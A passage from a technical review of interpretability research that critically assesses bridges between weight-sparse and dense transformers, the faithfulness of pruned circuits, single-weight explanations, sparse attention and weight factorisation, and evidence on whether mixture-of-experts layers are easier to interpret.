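The approximation still adds a lot of computation. Finishing the run from each of eight points takes 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 sublayer evaluations in each direction, or 4.5 full passes through a model. With L sublayers, computing every term takes (L + 1)/2 extra passes per direction, so the relative overhead grows with depth.

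### Editing the dense model through the sparse one

Gao and colleagues tested bridges by changing something understandable in the sparse model and checking whether the corresponding change had the expected effect in the dense model. They pruned the sparse model to find the circuit for a task, then chose by hand one channel that was important for the task and appeared to represent a feature of interest.

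They recorded the channel's activation on two versions of a prompt that should lead to different answers. If c is its value on the original prompt and c′ its value on the alternative, the change to the dense model's activations at each token is

α (c′ − c) b

where b is the row of the bridge's weights for that channel, rescaled because the two models' activations differ in size. The steering strength α runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the full difference. If the channel is 2 on a double quotation mark and −2 on a single one, for instance, the full edit adds −4b to the dense activations at that token.

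One experiment used the quotation task, with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse model. The chosen channel, at the input to the last attention layer, distinguished between single and double quotation marks. The dense model received a string that opened with a double mark, and the edit pushed its activations towards those for a single mark. This steeply raised the probability that the model would close the string with a single mark.

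The other experiment used the same dense model with a different sparse one. In Python, a colon follows "while True", but a new line follows "return True". The chosen channel, at the input to the last feed-forward layer, was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", and the edit moved the channel towards its value for "while True". This made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the probability rose less steeply than in the quotation task.

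Gao and colleagues describe the edits as at least partially successful. They plotted the probabilities on logarithmic axes, so a steep rise means that a probability grew many times over, but the new answer may still not be near certain.

The bridges carried some usable information from the sparse model to the dense one. But the results come from two hand-picked channels, so they don't show how often this works. Each task had its own sparse model, so there is no evidence that one sparse model can explain several behaviours of the same dense model. Both edits were also near the end of the network, where activations are already close to a prediction.

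The experiments also lack an important comparison with steering the dense model along the average difference between its own activations on the two kinds of prompt. If that worked equally well, the edits would be weak evidence that the sparse model had revealed anything new about the dense one.

### The cost of scattered zeros

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On an H100 GPU, the specialised circuits for multiplying blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights. Training also needs gradients for weights that are currently zero, because the algorithm has to select which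 of them to make nonzero again.

Better software could narrow the gap but probably not close it. Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of sparse models up to roughly the ability of GPT-3, rather than trying to explain the most capable models in full. They hope the same circuit patterns appear in larger dense models. They also suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less computation than covering everything the dense model does.

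The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the main limitations of weight-sparse training.

### When pruning finds a circuit the model doesn't use

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published a replication titled *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* on the forum LessWrong. It used small models trained on simple English stories and examined them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark.

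The main finding mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori compared them with the unpruned models and found four kinds of mismatch.

Drori turned the "he" or "she" task into a nonsense task by changing the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, though the real task needed only about ten. A language model has no reason to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning had probably assembled one from unrelated parts. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and searching through so many options is itself a form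 of training.

In the original model, an attention head attended from the end of the prompt to the name. The pruned model contained none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The pruned model still worked because it kept only channels that were strongly active on names and nearly silent elsewhere. An explanation based on the pruned model would therefore leave out how the original model finds the name.

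Some nodes played different roles in the original and pruned models. One node in the punctuation circuit distinguished questions from other sentences after pruning, but in the original model its activation on the last token didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one.

Circuits found by pruning can fail on new kinds of prompts. In the two-name task, the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model didn't rely on this shortcut, as it was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low loss.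 Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

Part of the problem may come from normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size before the output. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole activation vector has length 100. Normalisation divides by the length, so the ten nodes together contribute 0.1. If pruning keeps just one of these nodes but also shrinks the vector to length 10, that node alone contributes 0.1, so it seems to have the same effect as all ten did before.

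When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, so preventing this shortcut doesn't make pruned circuits reliable.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. But the comparison of circuit sizes depends on pruning, so researchers would need to repeat it with a better algorithm to know whether the sparse models' advantage remains. Drori also recommends against judging methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given loss, because this rewards misleading circuits.

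In the replication, Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values. Drori later wrote that using average values might have given more faithful circuits, although even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

At least one of the original circuits also passed a test on the unpruned model. This circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Their prediction would have been unlikely to hold if pruning had assembled the circuit from unrelated parts.

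This criticism applies less to the bridge experiments than to circuit diagrams, because pruning only suggested which channel to change and the dense model's response provided a separate check. Researchers could examine the rest of the circuit with stronger ablation tests.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether a short description can specify, across all the text a model might process, when a single nonzero weight matters. They do not use pruning or task-specific circuits.

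The researchers set one weight to zero, run the model and find the tokens where its predictions change most. A language model reads the passages containing these tokens and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which marks the positions where the weight should affect the predictions. For one weight in the sparse Python model, the best function marked the words "import" and "from".

To score a function f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f is true, and then everywhere except where f is false. If CE₀ is the original model's loss, CE_f the loss with the weight restored only where f is true, and ΔCE the increase in loss from removing the weight completely, then

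recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

The inverse score is calculated the same way, but with the weight restored only where f is false. The final score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse score, and a weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75. The function also can't be true on more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions like "always".

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where f is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.75. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0003, the inverse is 0.25. The score is then 0.75, just enough to pass.

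The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test used ten more pieces of text and required the average score to be high and clearly distinguishable from noise.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new text | Ten new texts, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from OpenAI | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
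| Drori's dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives higher figures of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which match the results on one new text. The strict test lowered the dense models' rates by a much larger proportion than the sparse models' rates. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia.

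Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

Weights with large effects were easier to explain. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strict test. The dense models had very few high-impact weights, and the sample from Pythia had none. This is expected if a dense model spreads each function over many weights. The result therefore shows that single weights are a poor unit for explaining dense models, which may still have other units that people can understand.

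The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and nearly all of them refer to the current token or its immediate neighbours. They can still reveal structure inside a neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model was active on numbers, and its nine input weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

These results come from sparse models trained independently. Repeating the test on a bridged model would show whether its weights are still as readable when it is also trained to match a dense model.

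### What has followed the bridge experiments

No study appears to have published new results on bridges by December 2026. Drori's code includes bridge training, and the Hugging Face user asher577 released a bridged model, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*. It has two layers, keeps about one weight in 64, and connects to a small dense model that Drori trained on stories. The release doesn't include results on how well the bridges work.

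Related work gives reason to doubt that a sparse model would resemble a dense one without them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. Circuits from the dense version shared few groups of connections with circuits from a version where 75% of the weights were zero, in some cases hardly more than a random baseline.

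When Sheng and Fu instead compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, the overlap looked high. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can select the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply.

Separately trained models can put the same function in different places, so low overlap doesn't prove that they use different algorithms. Bridges are trained to translate between the two models' activations, so researchers don't have to assume that a component has the same position in both.

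Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, converted in the opposite direction, from sparse to dense, to study how sparse and dense units relate. They trained a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, only eight of which could be active on a token, then distilled one of these layers into a dense one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons.

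If dense models work this way, a unit in a sparse model should correspond to a direction across many neurons in the dense model. Bridges allow for this because the row b in the steering formula can change every entry of the dense vector.

### Thinning out a trained model's attention

Researchers have made more progress with methods that start from the dense model's own weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues add a gate to every attention connection. A closed gate blocks the connection entirely, which standard attention can't do because it gives every earlier token a positive weight. The gate between tokens i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ and kⱼ are attention's existing query and key vectors and σ turns any number into a probability.

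Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss CE at or below a target τ. It does this by adding a penalty:

expected number of open gates + λ(CE − τ)

λ rises when the loss is above the target, so training puts more weight on prediction, and falls when the loss is below it, so training closes more gates. Draye, Lei and colleagues found that adding a KL loss against the original model also made training more stable.

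| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. In GPT-2, an attention head has fewer than one open connection per token on average, so it receives no information on most tokens.

On several standard tasks, the circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to nine. In the remaining heads, each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

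This is much stronger evidence of scaling than the bridge experiments provide, since OLMo has 7 billion parameters. But it covers only attention, and the feed-forward layers remain dense. In GPT-2, further training could change all the weights, so other parts of the model may now do work that attention used to do, which could happen with almost no change in loss. Draye, Lei and colleagues also tried replacing removed components with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, which is a risky criterion given Drori's results.

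### Factorising the dense weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, create sparse connections in feed-forward and attention layers without training a second model from the beginning. They approximate each dense weight matrix W as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. The column determines which few inputs the unit reads, and the row determines which few outputs it writes to. The algorithm searches for matrices A and B that minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over a small sample of the model's real activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Using real activations makes the fit prioritise the directions that the model uses.

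Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with factorised versions left about 27 million nonzero weights, 32% of the original number. Errors accumulated across the layers, and the next-token loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero weights reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The factorised model used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the model trained from scratch used 2.9 billion.

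On two of the four tasks, the two models' circuits performed about equally well for their size. On the other two, disabling the circuits from the model trained from the beginning had little effect or improved its answers. The factorised model's circuits mattered on all four tasks.

The advantage seems to come from sparse connections, not just from splitting each matrix into units. Yan and colleagues also used two methods to factorise one GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense matrices. With both methods, the circuits needed more connections than the sparse version's to achieve the same effect.

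These models are much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest ones, so the comparison doesn't show that factorising can produce equally simple circuits. The final training rewarded better predictions rather than closeness to the original GPT-2, so it could have changed how the model computes its predictions.

The units are only partly interpretable so far. Yan and colleagues examined six high-ranking units in a circuit for choosing a number larger than an earlier one, and linked four of them to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also found that some units interact, and they caution against assuming that each unit is independent or represents a single concept.

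## Whether experts are easier to interpret than dense layers

Splitting, upcycling and some forms of distillation produce layers made of experts, which people often assume are easier to understand than a dense layer. The neurons inside an expert might each respond to fewer concepts, or the expert as a whole might have a function that can be described briefly. Nearly all the evidence on both possibilities comes from models that were mixtures of experts from the start of training, rather than converted ones.

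### Detecting a concept from a few neurons

Herbst and colleagues compared six dense models with six mixtures using k-sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only k neurons. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of mathematical typesetting in LaTeX (such as being inside a fraction), 20 features of computer code and 10 features of plain text, such as starting with a capital letter. For each concept, the procedure has four steps:

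1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which have the concept.
2. For each neuron in a layer or expert, find its average activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it, and take the difference, ignoring sign.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the k neurons with the largest differences, using three-quarters of the tokens.
4. Test it on the remaining quarter.

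The test score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the marked tokens that have the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's tokens that the classifier marks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here k is the number of neurons the probe uses. A high score at k = 1 means that a single neuron tracks the concept, while a low score at k = 1 and a high score at k = 32 mean that the concept is spread over many neurons. Herbst and colleagues tried seven values of k from 1 to 64. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each concept.

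The mixtures did better in all four groups of concepts. Their lead was largest at k = 1, where experts often scored close to the maximum. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many weights in total and uses seven times as many on each token, so the number of weights doesn't explain the result. But the two models also differ in training data and other design choices, so those differences, routing, or both could explain it.

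Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which runs the largest share, scored lowest among the mixtures, though still above its dense counterparts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs one of the smallest shares, scored among the highest.

A high score at k = 1 doesn't quite show that a neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a neuron fires inside fractions and on Polish surnames. Few of the tokens outside fractions would be Polish surnames, so the neuron could score very well as a fraction detector despite having two unrelated meanings.

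### Routed tokens and the best of many experts

The comparison treats experts and dense layers differently in two ways that could both favour the experts.

A dense layer's probe uses all 5,000 tokens, but an expert's probe uses only those that the router sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues chose this to study each expert on the inputs it processes, and they acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. But the filter can change the proportion of tokens that have the concept, and F1 depends on this proportion. On a balanced sample, a useless classifier that always predicts "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert have the concept, the same classifier scores 0.95. A neuron's high F1 could therefore be due to the router's selection of tokens rather than the neuron's ability to detect the concept.

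Herbst and colleagues balanced the sample before filtering it, but they don't report the proportions after filtering or a baseline for each expert. The gap narrows as k grows, but a higher baseline could also produce this pattern, because it raises the scores of the weakest probes most, and those are the probes with one neuron.

The second difference is the number of candidates. The table shows how many layers or experts are compared to find the best one for each concept, and how many of the 5,000 tokens each would receive if the router spread them evenly.

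| Model | Share of experts that run | Neurons per layer or expert | Candidates | Tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 11,008 | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 14,336 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 768 | 6,144 | about 313 |

Picking the best of many noisy scores produces a high score even when no candidate is better than the others. If every probe in OLMoE were truly right 80% of the time, with about 156 test tokens each, the best of 1,024 would appear to be right about 90% of the time by luck. In OLMo-7B, with 32 candidates and 1,250 test tokens each, the best would appear to be right about 82% of the time. A separate set of tokens for choosing the expert would remove this bias, but Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set.

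The table also shows why the trend with sparser routing is hard to interpret. From Mixtral to Qwen3, the share of running experts falls, but the experts and the samples also get smaller, and the number of candidates grows. Any of these changes could raise the best score.

The paper's controls address other objections. Testing on held-out tokens prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising its training data, and the comparison with OLMo-7B controls for total size. Herbst and colleagues also counted how many experts reached at least 95% of the best score for each concept. The count shows whether the best expert is an isolated case, but not how high the scores would be by chance.

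A direct check would be to probe the dense model on sets of tokens that are just as small and filtered the same way. Another would be to probe an untrained mixture, since an untrained network did nearly as well as a trained one in Ye and colleagues' probing test. The advantage when probing a single neuron may well be real, but its size is uncertain, and it conflicts with Nick Cammarata's report that neurons in dense models and mixtures look roughly similar.

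### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then used a language model to describe whole experts. An expert can run on a token and still add almost nothing to the output, so they measured its activity by the length of the vector it adds:

gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

The test used the 40 passages of 32 tokens in which each expert's activity peaked highest. A language model received 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then had to use the label to distinguish 10 more of the expert's passages from 10 that strongly activated other experts in the same layer.

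Every expert in 14 layers of three mixture-of-experts models was labelled. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. Another completes phrases from role-playing games, such as "resistance to physical" with "damage".

When labels failed, they were often too narrow. One expert promoted ordinary verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise", but the language model labeled it an expert on achievement and overcoming, based on a few words like "defeat" and "prevail". That label matched only one in ten of the expert's test passages.

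These scores describe experts at their most active. The passages came from a sample of two million tokens, and an average OLMoE expert runs on an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000 in this sample. The label has to fit only 40 peaks in the expert's activity, so it could be wrong about nearly everything else the expert does. Geva and colleagues' early study of dense neurons had the same limitation. Herbst and colleagues applied the procedure only to experts, so we don't know how well it would label a random group of neurons from a dense layer.

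To check whether the labels describe an expert's effect on the output, they wrote new test sentences from the labels alone. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert being tested should run on the last "the" and make "room" more likely. They tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each and ranked all the experts in the layer by how much they directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the expert being tested came first or elsewhere in the top eight. It didn't run on 80% of the sentences written for other experts.

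The top-eight criterion is easy to meet. Only eight of OLMoE's 64 experts run on each token, so any expert that runs and raises the target word's score at all is in the top eight. An expert chosen at random would also be idle on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% on the control sentences is roughly what chance would give. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence still shows that the labels predict when an expert runs, including on sentences that weren't used to write the labels.

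Herbst and colleagues present this as causal evidence, but the method calculates an expert's direct contribution to a word's score without switching the expert off. It therefore misses effects that pass through later layers and doesn't test whether other experts would compensate if this one were missing.

### Superposition in toy mixtures

In theory, a mixture should also have cleaner neurons, because features in different experts have separate hidden layers, which should reduce superposition.

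Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by extending Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Their networks had to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense version used all 20 dimensions at once, while the mixtures divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

One study measured superposition by the number of features stored per dimension, where any value above one means features must overlap. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and the mixture-of-experts models stored fewer as the number of experts increased.

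Part of this trend may come from the formula, which for a mixture is

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here k is the number of experts that run, m is the number of dimensions per expert, Wᵉ contains expert e's weights, and ‖Wᵉ‖² is roughly the number of features the expert stores. The paper describes pₑ as the average gate of expert e. If so, the pₑ add up to one, and dividing by k lowers the result for models that run more experts. The mixtures with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran one, two and five respectively, so the formula alone would favour the models with more experts. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert mixture doesn't have this problem, because k is 1 for both.

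The mixtures stored features more cleanly, but the dense model reconstructed them more accurately than every mixture at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Superposition was apparently useful, and the mixtures were easier to interpret partly because they stored less.

The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, which is not the same as having one concept per neuron. Two features can be stored in directions at right angles, so that they don't interfere, while each neuron still responds to both. The toy result therefore doesn't directly predict what Herbst and colleagues measured. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson say it is uncertain whether their findings transfer to real language models.

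A larger experiment gives partial support. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model from scratch on the same billion tokens. Each model had five layers and used the same number of weights per token. They then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features. They found 3,226 features specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the mixture and 18,940 shared.

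The smaller number for the mixture fits the toy result. But many of the "shared" features had unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, so the counts are rough. The mixture's own features were also active more often than the shared ones, which is odd for a model the paper describes as more specialised. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati didn't examine what any of the features meant.

### What experts specialise in

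Some researchers have found experts that specialize in subjects such as law or biology, while others have found that routing mostly follows individual words and punctuation. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrower tasks than either view suggests.

To test this, Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into clusters at different levels of detail, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. They scored each expert from 0 to 1 by how far the words it promotes differ from the layer's average. The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. Experts in late layers generally scored much higher with narrow clusters, which they take as evidence that these experts perform narrow tasks.

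However, finer clusters tend to raise this score regardless of what the experts do, because merging clusters can never increase it. For example, if an expert promotes only closing brackets and the rest of its layer promotes commas, the difference shows up only if brackets and commas are in separate clusters rather than a single "punctuation" cluster. The result does show that broad subjects miss much of what distinguishes experts, but not that 5,000 clusters is the right level of detail.

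Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoided choosing categories in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a sum over experts, so each feature's activation also splits exactly into a part from each expert:

fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ·Eⱼ(x)) + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the vector that feature i reads with and bᵢ is a constant. They said that an expert "dominates" a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the feature's activation on average. Between 57% and 62% of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert.

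Many of the groups of features dominated by a single expert had a clear theme. In layer 30, 87% of the sampled features dominated by one expert concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of features from other experts. Another expert covered web pages, and a third covered geometry. But one expert dominated features about both algorithms and physical fitness, so an expert can be as polysemantic as a neuron. About 28% of the layer's experts dealt mainly with features that aren't subjects, such as punctuation, document structure and names. The study covers one model, and the theme percentages come from four experts chosen as examples.

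### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation isn't a property of the router at all. Because a standard router only multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P, its scores for two tokens differ by at most

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector. If two tokens have nearly the same vector, they must get nearly the same scores. The reverse doesn't hold, since P can ignore some of the differences between vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five mixtures.

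This explains how routing works, but it doesn't rule out meaningful experts. If the model gives similar vectors to tokens with similar roles, an expert that handles one region of the space will also have a recognisable role. The paper's stronger evidence is three cases where routing doesn't match what people would expect.

One example uses 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. When a mixture-of-experts model processed two models' solutions to the same problem, the sets of experts it used most overlapped by about 60%, no more than for one model's solutions to different problems. If experts specialised in mathematical topics, we would expect more overlap when the problem was the same. The result is easier to explain if they specialise in things like notation and sentence structure, which vary between models, so it fits Herbst and colleagues' account fairly well.

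In another case, the model used almost the same experts to read two different prompts, and this held for several pairs of prompts. Once it started to answer, it used different experts for the two prompts in some pairs but not in others.

The last case is the hardest to reconcile with simple labels. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, and the loss on prompts rose by less than 10%. The same removal did much more harm once the text included the model's answers. An expert's role can depend on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating an answer, and a label based on ordinary web text could miss this. They found no comparable effect in a similar test on ERNIE, so this isn't a general property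 of mixture-of-experts models.

### The same few experts everywhere

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined three mixture-of-experts models on MMLU questions, which they sorted into nine subject areas. Any two areas shared most of their top experts, with an average overlap of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. In each layer, a "standing committee" of one to five experts ranked highly in nearly every area, and in one layer the committee received 70% of the routing weight.

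The choice of token may explain much of the similarity in routing across subjects. By default, the test recorded the router's scores only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end in much the same way whatever their subject, so the vectors at that token may differ least between subjects, and similar vectors lead to similar routing.

A supplementary experiment supports this explanation. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers for which they list results, eight of the 28 committee members also belonged to the same layer's MMLU committee. That is well above the roughly one expected by chance, so a few experts seem to be general, but most of the committee changes with the type of text.

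They also disabled the committees in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which cut the share of MMLU questions the model answered correctly from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The model clearly needs these experts for MMLU. But as they acknowledge, they didn't disable an equal number of other experts for comparison, so the result doesn't show that committee members are unusually important.

### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

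Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. For each of nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, they scored every neuron in six mixtures by the size of its contribution to the output, including its expert's gate. They then took the top 6.25% in each layer.

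Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds. The selected neurons were concentrated in a minority of experts, so some overlap would occur just because the same experts run. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if the same number of neurons were chosen at random from each expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the specialisation also exists within experts.

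Most experts contained important neurons for several kinds of text, but in unequal proportions. For each kind, between 13% and 23% of the experts held significantly more than their share of the neurons selected for that kind alone. The router also tended to choose those experts more often for new text of the same kind. An expert can therefore look like a generalist if we count the kinds of text it has important neurons for, and like a specialist if we compare its share of the neurons for each kind.

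If this is right, the boundaries between experts only partly match how the model divides up its computation. Zhou and colleagues' pruning results are mixed on whether neurons are the better unit. With a quarter of the capacity removed from GLM-4.7-Flash, removing individual neurons gave a higher average score than removing whole experts (71.9 compared with 69.0). With half removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing whole experts did better (60.8 compared with 52.7 for the better of their two methods).

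### What carries over to converted models

Splitting a dense layer into experts leaves each neuron's weights unchanged, so it can't by itself make a neuron less polysemantic. Grouping can still make related neurons easier to find, but in the tests on split T5 models, the match between groups and functions was patchy.

A split model could still score higher than its dense original on Herbst and colleagues' test. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 fraction tokens and 100 surname tokens. As a fraction detector, it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If the router sends all the fractions to the neuron's expert but only ten of the surnames, precision on the routed tokens rises to 0.91 and F1 to 0.95. The neuron hasn't changed, but the converted model uses it for a narrower purpose by dropping whatever it contributed on the other 90 surnames. If that contribution mattered, the conversion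 has made the model easier to interpret at the expense of faithfulness to the dense original.

Upcycling can change the neurons, because training continues after the layer is copied. But upcycling usually produces a few full-size experts, and often two of eight run on each token. Mixtral has this layout and scored lowest among the mixtures in the probing study. Muennighoff and colleagues guess that upcycling caused Mixtral's weak specialisation, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick share that guess, but Mixtral's large experts could also explain the weak specialisation.

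The toy models suggest that the router's initialization also affects how interpretable the experts are. When Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson initialized the router to send particular features to particular experts, each expert tended to store the most important of its assigned features cleanly. With this initialization, 34% of the experts stored no feature cleanly, compared with 46% with an ordinary random one. Methods that first teach an upcycled model's router to separate subjects might therefore produce more interpretable experts, though nobody seems to have tested this in a language model.

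Distillation can change the neurons most, since the student learns new weights. But a student's experts won't necessarily divide up the concepts between them. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that experts inside sparse autoencoders often learn overlapping or identical features. Their training method reduced this redundancy by 99% compared with earlier versions, so the problem seems fixable, but only if designers look for it.

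No published study appears to compare the interpretability of a dense model, a conversion of it and a mixture of experts trained from scratch. The upcycling experiments of Nakamura and colleagues and of Muennighoff and colleagues produced suitable sets of models. Probing the models in each set on the same tokens, with the same number of candidate neurons, would show whether conversion makes neurons easier to interpret and how much of the benefit requires training a mixture from scratch.

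## Testing whether the converted model works like the original

Readable experts or circuits in the converted model explain the original only if both models work the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers who look inside a more readable stand-in model for circuits that produce deception and find none. They can't conclude that the original has none unless the stand-in uses the same mechanisms.

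Researchers can compare the two models in six ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. They get equal scores on benchmarks.
2. They give the same answers to individual inputs.
3. They give nearly the same probabilities, so the KL divergence between them is small.
4. Each converted layer's output is close to the original layer's.
5. They still agree on inputs unlike those used for the conversion.
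6. They respond in the same way when someone changes matching parts.

The order isn't strict, because a small error inside a layer can still change the predictions a lot. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can be used to explain closed ones, describes a similar progression, comparing first observations, then interventions, then mechanisms.

### Equal scores and different answers

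Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on 20% of them. On a test of 100 questions, for example, one model might get only questions 1 to 10 wrong and the other only questions 11 to 20. If their errors were independent, we would expect just one of them to be right on about 18 questions.

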